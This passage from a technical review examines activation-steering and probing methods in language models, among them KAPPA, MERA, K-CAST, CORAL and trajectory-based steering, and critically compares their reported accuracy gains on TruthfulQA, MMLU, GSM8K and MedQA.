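Real hidden states have thousands of entries, which is more than the number of examples used to estimate Σ, so Σ has no inverse and λ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average variance of an entry within a class (τ is 1 in the example). They tested 13 values from τ/1000 to 1000τ, as well as the mean difference.

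The researchers studied two concepts, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and sentiment in Yelp reviews, in Qwen3.5 9B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In each model, they used a layer a little before the middle. They computed the directions on half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the other half.

For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false answer. For sentiment, they measured how much steering changed the log-odds of positive versus negative words after a review followed by the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

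A direction could come out ahead merely because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect:

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p_before ‖ p_after)

where p_before and p_after are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. They used 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they set the budget at the K that the mean difference produced when its length was a tenth of the hidden state's, or a hundredth for Gemma. They then estimated the effect of every other direction at the strength where it reached the same K.

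For every model and both concepts, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering. Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference, and no direction steered clearly better than the mean difference.

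The reasoning from the two-entry example explains much of this result. In the real models, the cosine between the probe end of the family and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. If the answer responded only to the part of a push along the mean difference, the direction at λ = τ should have had 38% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in Llama and 33% in Qwen. The measured effects were 21% and 25%. In Gemma, the predicted effect was 33% but the measured effect was 64%, so other parts of the push must have mattered.

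Sentiment looked like an exception because the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect on new reviews. But the probe's texts contained up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

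| Concept and model | Different texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, sentiment behaved much more like truthfulness. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing the instruction reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. The effect of the intermediate direction also fell, but it was now larger than that of the mean difference. Even then, steering worked best at a larger λ than probing did.

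The ordering also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference hardly affected truthfulness. When the researchers rotated hidden states toward a direction instead of adding it, the ordering held in all four cases where they could match the side effect. So there is good evidence that the best push for these models lies closer to the mean difference, but how much worse the probe direction performs depends on the text, the layer and the model.

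These results don't show how many wrong answers steering would correct. At the fixed budget, steering along the mean difference raised the true answer's log-probability relative to the best false answer by 0.33 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. In the earlier example, the model scored Sydney 1.0 higher than Canberra, so even a gain of 0.60 would leave Sydney ahead. Sadeghi and Becker did not report accuracy on TruthfulQA. When they steered models toward "I don't know" in a separate experiment, few wrong answers became correct. A stronger push would change more answers but have larger side effects.

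They also calculated their directions with a formula instead of training a probe, and used texts that contain a single answer. Park and colleagues' knowledge probes have a weight vector for each lettered option, so we can't assume the 21% to 64% applies to those probes.

### Reliability across models, prompts and questions

A direction computed in one model can be translated for use in another with a linear map between the two models' hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. A translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the receiving model's own probe achieved, while a translated mean difference had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. The probe percentages are high partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Measured by d′, which has no upper limit, the probes kept 65% to 79%. They still kept a larger share than the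 mean difference in nine of twelve comparisons, but all twelve involve the same three models.

Steering can also be unreliable within one model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors had substantial limitations even on prompts like those used to produce them. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made the vectors fail. They also found that spurious biases can contribute to a vector's effect. For instance, a vector that partly encodes a preference for the letter A would seem to work when the desired answer is A and fail when it is B.

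An average effect can hide such failures. If a vector raises the margin of the desired answer by 1 on 70 questions and lowers it by 0.5 on 30 others, the average is still a gain of 0.55.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties that predict when steering is unreliable. He applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired hidden states pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither difference well.

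Steering was also more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the mean difference. This pattern may not hold when comparing models. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, yet it steered about as strongly as Qwen's did, with a similar side effect.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, compared many more models. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters:

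- DoLa, which Park and colleagues also used as a baseline, leaves the hidden states alone. It favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one.
- Function vectors are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with solved examples. The researcher adds them to a hidden state in a prompt without examples.
- Task vectors are hidden states from a prompt with solved examples. They replace a hidden state in a prompt without them.

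The original results for DoLa came from the first LLaMA models. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models and found that it raised single-answer accuracy on TruthfulQA for two, made no difference for five and lowered it for three. LLaMA 7B gained 6 percentage points, while Qwen2 72B lost 5. These were the best results from a search over settings, so a user who couldn't tune the method on the test questions might do worse.

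The study tested function and task vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or a country's capital, and compared them with the accuracy the model reached with five solved examples in the prompt. Function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task with the default settings, and in 52% after a search over settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. The study didn't include probe directions or contrastive activation addition, so it is only indirect evidence about them, but it is a reason not to generalise from two or three models.

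### Restoring correct type predictions in code

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, report a clearer success. They asked five models to fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript programs. An annotation specifies what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number or text.

They began with programs where the model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, until the model made a mistake. These edits don't change what the program does. In one example, renaming a variable from "config" to "__tmp0" made the model predict "Repository" instead of the correct type, "dict" (a Python dictionary).

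Lucchetti and Guha computed a steering vector for each layer from hundreds of pairs of original and edited programs. Each vector was the average hidden state for the original programs minus the average for the edited ones, at the last token before the missing type. They added the vectors at five adjacent layers. On new TypeScript programs with a mixture of edits, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. When the only edits were renamed types, it corrected up to 80%.

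Several controls make the result convincing. Random vectors did much worse, and in nearly all cases so did putting two solved examples in the prompt. Vectors computed from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python as vectors computed from Python. No type was the correct answer for more than four of the 100 programs in a test set, so a vector that favoured one type could have corrected at most 4%. Adding the same vector must therefore have led the model to different answers in different programs, as a fixed vector would also need to do on multiple-choice questions.

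Steering helped less when the wrong type was still compatible with the program, for instance when the model had given a vague type instead of a specific one. The test sets contained only programs the model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero and steering could not lower it. On an ordinary benchmark, steering could also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

For each wrong prediction, Lucchetti and Guha had an equivalent program that the same model had handled correctly, so they could use the model's hidden state on that program as the target. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, a researcher usually has no equivalent question that the model answers correctly and must derive the direction from labelled answers. That direction may also pick up wording that happens to correlate with the labels.

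## Adjusting each hidden state to match the probe's choice

A fixed vector changes the hidden state in the same way for every question, even though the correct letter varies. KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment), the method of Park and colleagues, calculates a separate change for each hidden state. It takes the answer from the knowledge probe and uses the prediction probe to determine where in the hidden state to put it.

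### The smallest change that copies the probe's scores

For a question with k options, each probe gives k scores to the hidden state h:

s_know = W_knowᵀh + b_know

s_pred = W_predᵀh + b_pred

KAPPA looks for the hidden state h′ that is closest to h and to which the prediction probe gives the scores s_know:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_predᵀh′ + b_pred = s_know

Park and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers. A shorter argument gives the same result.

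1. Moving h perpendicular to all of the prediction probe's weight vectors doesn't affect its scores and only adds distance. The smallest change is therefore a weighted sum of those vectors, W_pred c, where c holds one number per option.
2. Adding W_pred c to h changes the prediction scores by W_predᵀW_pred c, which has to equal s_know − s_pred.
3. Solving for c and adding W_pred c to h gives

h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀW_pred)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

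The inverse corrects for the lengths of the weight vectors and the overlap between them. If the vectors for options A and B aren't perpendicular, moving the hidden state along A's vector to raise A's score also changes B's. The inverse exists as long as no weight vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Take a question with two options, the hidden state h = (2, 1, −2), and probes whose constants are zero.

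| Probe | Weights for option 1 | Weights for option 2 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 and 1 |
| Knowledge | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.4 and 2.2 |

The prediction probe predicts that the model will choose option 1, but the knowledge probe picks option 2. The prediction probe's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the matrix to invert is the identity. KAPPA therefore adds −2.4 to the first entry of h and 1.2 to the second, which gives h′ = (−0.4, 2.2, −2). The prediction scores are now −0.4 and 2.2, so the predicted choice changes to option 2. The third entry stays at −2 because its weights in the prediction probe are zero.

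This push has length 2.68, nearly as long as h, which has length 3. A push of just over 0.71 would have flipped the choice, since it only has to close the difference of 1 between the two prediction scores. KAPPA makes the smallest change that copies all the scores, which can be much larger than the smallest change that alters the answer.

### Strength, layers and tokens

Park and colleagues also allow a stronger version, in which the prediction scores have to equal

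α s_know + β sign(s_know)

The number α multiplies the knowledge scores, which widens the differences between options. The number β raises every positive score and lowers every negative one by the same amount. With α = 1 and β = 5, the targets in the example would be −5.4 and 7.2. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the original formula.

In their main experiments, they set β to 0 and α to 30 when they changed one layer, or 10 when they changed several, for every model and benchmark. With α = 30, the targets in the example become −12 and 66, and the push is 22 times as long as h. In a real model the ratio depends on the size of the probe's weights and scores, but α = 30 does far more than match the two probes. The push still doesn't change the part of h perpendicular to the prediction probe's weight vectors. But models like Llama rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward step,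 so a very long push makes the rest of the hidden state relatively smaller.

The method adjusts the hidden states at one, three or six consecutive layers. It chooses the layers with the most accurate knowledge probes from those where the prediction probe passes the 85% mark. When it adjusts several layers, each later probe receives a hidden state already altered by the earlier adjustments, although the probes were trained on unaltered hidden states.

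KAPPA adjusts the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and then at every token the model generates. On a multiple-choice question, only the first adjustment affects the answer, because the model has to output just one symbol.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with two other methods, one of which was contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer. They computed the vector as the mean difference in activations between prompts ending in the correct option's symbol and prompts ending in a random wrong one, and chose the layer that gave the highest validation accuracy.

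The other is DoLa, which leaves the hidden states alone and ranks tokens by

log p_last(token) − log p_early(token)

where p_last and p_early are the probabilities after the last layer and after an earlier one. Suppose the earlier layer gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 10%, and the last layer gives Sydney 67% and Canberra 25%. Sydney's probability has risen by a factor of 1.1 and Canberra's by 2.5, so DoLa prefers Canberra. The method works if the later layers are moving toward the correct answer, and fails if they are moving away from it.

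The table gives accuracy in per cent on the six benchmarks chosen for their large knowledge-prediction gap. Each number after KAPPA is the number of layers changed.

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | CAA | DoLa | KAPPA, 1 | KAPPA, 3 | KAPPA, 6 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-Algorithmic | 45.1 | 45.1 | 42.4 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
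| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-NLP | 59.6 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH-Algorithmic | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
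| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH-NLP | 61.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ-Religion | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

KAPPA raised accuracy in every row, regardless of how many layers it changed. With six layers changed, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, which closed about 86% of the gap to its probe's accuracy. Qwen's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, which closed only about 25% of the gap, even though its probe is more accurate than Llama's.

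Changing six layers worked best in nine of the twelve rows, but it can also lower accuracy. On BBQ-Religion, Llama scored 76.5% with three layers changed and 68.8% with six. On the MMLU social sciences, where the probe offers no advantage, changing six layers lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.0% to 70.5% and its agreement with the probe from 90.5% to 86.0%. The later probes may have become unreliable on hidden states altered by the earlier changes. Anyone using the method would have to choose the number of layers on validation questions, so the best figure in each row is slightly optimistic.

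Higher agreement also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. For Llama on TruthfulQA, changing one layer instead of six gave slightly higher agreement (78.8% against 77.6%) but accuracy 5.7 points lower. The six-layer version uses six knowledge probes, so when its answer differs from the choice of the probe used to measure agreement, the other probes may have steered it.

DoLa lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve rows, which fits Da Silva and colleagues' finding that it seldom helped models other than those its inventors had used.

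The comparison with contrastive activation addition is less clear because the two methods differed in strength and the number of layers they changed. Contrastive activation addition always changed one layer, with a multiplier of 1. Park and colleagues also tested KAPPA on one layer, with α = 80, which allows a closer comparison on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Unchanged | CAA | KAPPA, α = 30 | KAPPA, α = 80 | Probe |
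|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5 | not reported | 81.3 | 84.0 | 89.1 |

With one layer changed and α = 30, KAPPA did worse than the fixed vector on four of the five models. It did better on all five with α = 80, but a larger multiplier might have helped the fixed vector too. The advantage of adapting the change to each question is therefore well supported for Llama but uncertain for the others.

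The table also suggests that α = 30 was too weak for most models. Even at α = 80, the Qwen models covered only 22% to 47% of the distance to their probes, compared with 62% for Mistral and 69% for Llama.

### What the gains say about the model

The knowledge probe's choice is at least as accurate as KAPPA's output in 35 of the 36 results in the first table. The exception is Qwen on BBQ-Religion with six layers changed, where KAPPA is more accurate by 0.2 points. So on a multiple-choice test, someone who has trained the probes would usually do better using the knowledge probe's answer than steering the model toward it.

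KAPPA also moves the model toward the probe when the probe is less accurate than the model. On GSM8K, the probe for Qwen3 14B has an accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 63.5% for the model itself. Changing one layer raised their agreement from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%, below the probe's. With three layers changed, the model's accuracy was 61.3%.

The formula works the same way wherever the target scores come from. If a researcher replaced s_know with scores that favour a random option, KAPPA would push the model toward that option. The results are therefore evidence that the model's output depends on the prediction probe's directions. They don't show that the later layers can use the knowledge probe's directions, or that the knowledge probe detects the model's knowledge rather than patterns it learned from its labels.

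Park and colleagues give some evidence that KAPPA doesn't simply rewrite the scores of the answer symbols. At the layers they changed, the prediction probe's directions lie at an average angle of 65° to 70° to the directions that the model's output matrix uses for those symbols, so the later layers must still do some processing to turn the change into a choice of symbol.

### The same change applied to written answers

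If KAPPA acts on something more general than the choice of a symbol, it might also improve answers that the model writes out. Park and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5 7B the questions without options. They kept the probes from the multiple-choice version and adjusted one layer at every generated token. GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | KAPPA, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|
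| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 44.2% |
| BBQ-Age | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 90.7% |

It is unclear what the probes measure here, because their scores stand for the first, second, third and fourth options, and the prompt has no options. The gain on TruthfulQA is also small in absolute terms. The multiple-choice test set has 2,208 prompts, made from 276 questions with their options in eight different orders, and the two percentages correspond to 115 and 122 correct answers out of 276. A difference of seven answers could easily be chance if steering also changed some other answers from wrong to right and some from right to wrong.

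On GSM8K, steering lowered Qwen's accuracy by almost one percentage point from the 91.6% it reaches when it writes out its working. In the multiple-choice format, KAPPA raised accuracy from 47.8% to 49.6% at best. The probe was only 50.3% accurate, so adjusting toward its choices could not make up for the model's lack of space to write out its calculations.

### Scaling the push by the predicted error

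KAPPA changes every hidden state, including those of questions that the model would have answered correctly. MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduce, steers only when a probe predicts an error. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) formulates it, MERA looks for the smallest vector v that brings the predicted error p̂ down to a threshold t:

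minimise ‖v‖² subject to p̂(h + v) ≤ t

If p̂ comes from a linear probe with a logistic function, σ(wᵀh + b), the same reasoning as for KAPPA gives the answer directly. Only movement along w changes the prediction, so the best push runs straight down that direction:

v = −max(0, wᵀh + b − log(t/(1 − t))) · w/‖w‖²

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance of error, the threshold is 50%, and w has length 2. An 80% chance corresponds to wᵀh + b = log 4 = 1.39, and 50% corresponds to 0, so the push v has length 1.39/2 = 0.69. If the probe instead gives a 40% chance of error, v is zero and the model runs as usual.

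MERA always shifts the hidden state in the direction of w, and only the size of the shift varies from question to question. KAPPA varies both the size and the direction. A single direction for "less likely to be wrong" can't specify which option to choose, so with MERA, as with any fixed vector, the later layers determine the option.

Hedström and colleagues claim that their calibration provably improves performance, or leaves the model unchanged when no confident correction is possible. This guarantee can hold only to the extent that new questions resemble those used for calibration. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), which proposes another way to set the steering strength, reports that MERA notably improves accuracy and consistently outperforms contrastive activation addition. It also says that MERA is mainly for tasks with labelled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended text.

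*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compares MERA with its own method at making models less toxic while preserving their accuracy on MMLU. MERA always improved on inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads by a fixed amount. In Gemma 2 2B, MERA did about as well as inference-time intervention with the paper's scaling added. In the other settings, it preserved less accuracy for the same reduction in toxicity than every method that used this scaling, and the difference was especially large in two sizes of Qwen2.5. These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and reducing toxicity is a different problem from choosing the right option, so they only hint at how MERA compares on multiple-choice questions.

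### Choosing the sign of the push

A fixed vector can fail because it helps one kind of question and harms another by the same amount. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, when they asked models whether short logical arguments were valid. Models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with absurd conclusions. For example, "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" is valid but sounds wrong.

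The steering vector was the average hidden state on training arguments that the model had judged correctly, minus the average on those it had misjudged. Adding it at a fixed strength raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, no fixed strength between −3 and 3 was better than leaving the model unchanged. A negative strength made the models more accurate on valid arguments but less accurate on invalid ones, and a positive strength did the opposite.

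They therefore let each argument's hidden state determine the sign. Their method, K-CAST, works as follows.

1. Store the hidden states of the labelled training arguments, with y = 1 for valid and y = −1 for invalid.
2. For a new argument, find the k stored hidden states that point in the most similar directions, as measured by the cosine.
3. Let ŷ be the majority label among these neighbours.
4. Replace h with h − ŷ α v, where v is the steering vector and α its strength.

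K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. A simpler version, which compares the new hidden state with the average hidden states for valid and invalid arguments, reached 81.0%. Qwen2.5 3B stayed at 85.3% with K-CAST, but its accuracy depended less on how believable the arguments were.

The neighbours' vote is a prediction of the correct answer, because the question is whether the argument is valid. The procedure resembles KAPPA in that a classifier trained on labelled examples determines the answer and steering transfers it to the output. If the vote alone were right on 95% of the arguments, 92.6% accuracy after steering would mean that the steered model was slightly less accurate than the classifier. The 15-point gain is good evidence that the vector controls the model's answer, but weaker evidence that the model now reasons better.

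Tests on two other reasoning tasks gave similar results. With fixed vectors computed from these arguments, Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.8 points on ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems, while Gemma 2 9B lost 10. On the second task, which tests whether a model notices when formal logic and common sense diverge, Qwen's score did not change and Gemma's fell by 6.4 points.

### Steering only when a solution goes off course

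While a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can monitor its hidden states and intervene partway. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. They asked the model to begin each step with "Step" and a number, and recorded the hidden state just before each marker.

They reduced the hidden states from correct training solutions to a few dimensions and averaged them separately for each step. The averages μ₁, μ₂ and so on form an "ideal trajectory". For a new solution with reduced hidden states z₁, z₂ and so on, they measured the current deviation and the total so far:

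δ_j = ‖z_j − μ_j‖

D_j = sum of δ_i over all steps i up to j

If either value exceeds its threshold for that step, the method pushes the hidden state toward μ_j. This can happen several times during one solution, or not at all.

Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on problems with seven. It hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. At least 97% of the solutions that had been correct stayed correct. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 six-step and 65 seven-step problems, which would make the gains 13 and 5 problems. Those 18 problems would add about 1.4 percentage points to accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 questions.

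The ideal trajectory contains no information about which number is the right answer to a particular problem. If these gains hold up in larger samples, they can't come from a probe supplying the answer, as KAPPA's could. But Sun and colleagues tested only models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

The same paper measures how much it helps to intervene selectively. A linear classifier using hidden states from the last steps predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Sun and colleagues then tried several interventions, first on every problem and then only on the 12% where the classifier predicted an error. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

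| Intervention just before the final answer | Every problem | Predicted errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "Wait, let me double check." | −30.5 | −0.7 |
| Insert "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Insert another "Step" marker | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Steer the last five layers toward longer reasoning | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Most of the benefit came from not spoiling correct solutions. The classifier can flag a solution as probably wrong, but the flag doesn't show the model how to fix it. The extra step marker corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier had flagged, but spoiled 14 correct ones that it had flagged by mistake.

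Selective steering works better when the aim is only to stop the model from answering. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on PopQA trivia questions, either always or only when a probe predicted that the model couldn't reach the answer. With the strengths set so that both versions did equal harm, selective steering increased abstention on uncertain wrong answers more in every model: 29 percentage points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

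Detecting an error late in an answer may be of little use, because the model has already generated the wrong words. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng et al., 2025) therefore has the model go back and regenerate the tokens that led to the error, this time with steering. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on TruthfulQA and six multiple-choice datasets.

### Correcting the probabilities instead of the hidden state

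In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) use a probe to adjust the option probabilities after the model has finished. They call this steering, although it leaves the hidden states unchanged. They wanted to improve both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

CORAL appends each option to the question in turn, runs the model on each version, and averages the hidden states over the tokens of the option. From this average, a small neural network predicts how far the model's probability p_j for option j is from the ideal:

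r_j = 1 − p_j if option j is correct, and −p_j if it is not

The sum of the squared r_j is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities. The method then subtracts the question's average predicted r_j from each predicted r_j and adds the result to p_j. It replaces any negative values with zero and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A parameter can make the correction stronger or weaker, but adding the correction without scaling it worked best.

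In the example with Australia's capital, the model gave the four cities probabilities of 5%, 67%, 25% and 3%. If the network predicts corrections of −2, −30, +35 and −3 points, the new probabilities are 3%, 37%, 60% and 0%, and the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra.

The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after the correction. The prompt included solved examples in both cases. Miao and colleagues trained one network on CommonsenseQA and RACE (a set of reading-comprehension questions) and another on MMLU. They used the first network, without retraining it, for the last four benchmarks.

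| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 |
| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 → 73.5 | 64.3 → 74.4 | 54.2 → 63.8 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 81.4 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 |
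| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 |

Miao and colleagues summarise the gains as 10% on the first three benchmarks and 14% on the other four. These are relative increases, equivalent to average gains of 5.9 and 7.6 percentage points. The slides for their talk at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, list a rise from 27.4% to 45.7% for Mistral on Math-MC. In the paper, Mistral already scored 44.9% with solved examples alone, so the slide must use a weaker baseline.

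Calibration often improves more than accuracy. The measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Mistral on MMLU, this error fell from 18.5 to 3.3 points.

CORAL transfers to new benchmarks better than KAPPA, but the size of its gains probably depends on how the model had to answer. The gains are large on RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, where the standard test software usually compares the probabilities of the options' full texts without listing the options in the prompt. They are only 0.3 to 3.1 points on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where the software usually has the model choose a letter. Park and colleagues measured 90.9% for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, 16 points above CORAL's corrected score, when the prompt listed three options and the model only had to name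 one. Dropping one of the usual four options makes the questions easier, but probably not by 16 points, so a better prompt may improve accuracy on this benchmark more than the probe does.

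## When the probe succeeds and steering does not

KAPPA raised accuracy on tests where the model only had to name an option. Three studies from 2026 tried to correct answers that a model writes out in full, such as medical reasoning or advice about a patient's message. In each, a linear probe detected information related to the errors, but steering either corrected only a minority of the errors or spoiled about as many answers as it fixed.

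### Errors on medical questions the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model wrote ten solutions to each of 10,178 training questions, reasoning step by step before choosing a letter. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so repeated attempts often differed. If at least six of the ten solutions were right, Liu labelled any wrong ones longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of wrong solutions are that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. About 31% of the wrong solutions received this label.

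These errors look like good targets for steering, since the model can clearly produce the right answer. Liu trained a probe to distinguish overthinking from other errors, using the hidden state at the last token of each solution, after the model had given its answer. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, but always predicting "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time, since the data had 2,000 overthinking errors and 4,000 others. It correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 62.3%, where chance is 50%. (The abstract wrongly calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy.) Another probe, trained to separate overthinking errors from correct solutions to the same questions, reached 81.5%.

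Neither probe predicts which option is correct. They classify finished solutions.

Liu then steered the model as it wrote solutions to up to 1,273 test questions. Most of the steering directions were either probe weight vectors or mean differences between correct solutions and solutions with a certain kind of error. At a typical strength, the steering vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. The table groups the 29 configurations and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

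| Direction | Configurations | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for the kind of error the hidden state resembles | 2 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Shared direction (the average over all kinds of error) | 1 | −12.1 |
| Probe direction | 9 | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Mean difference, added at three or five layers | 2 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Mean difference computed at the end of the prompt | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
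| Correctness direction within a small subspace | 5 | −6.2 to −2.6 |
| Direction for one kind of error within a small subspace | 6 | −0.8 to +1.8 |

Of the 29 configurations, none raised accuracy significantly and seven lowered it significantly, so Liu's summary that all of them had roughly no effect understates the harm. A small gain is still possible in any single case. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference that changed accuracy by −0.2 points runs from −2.8 to +2.4.

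Steering with that same configuration corrected 32% of the model's wrong answers and made 17% of its right ones wrong, a gain of about 142 questions and a loss of about 144. Some answers would have changed without steering, because the model still samples its words at the temperature of 0.1 used for these tests. Its accuracy without steering ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across runs.

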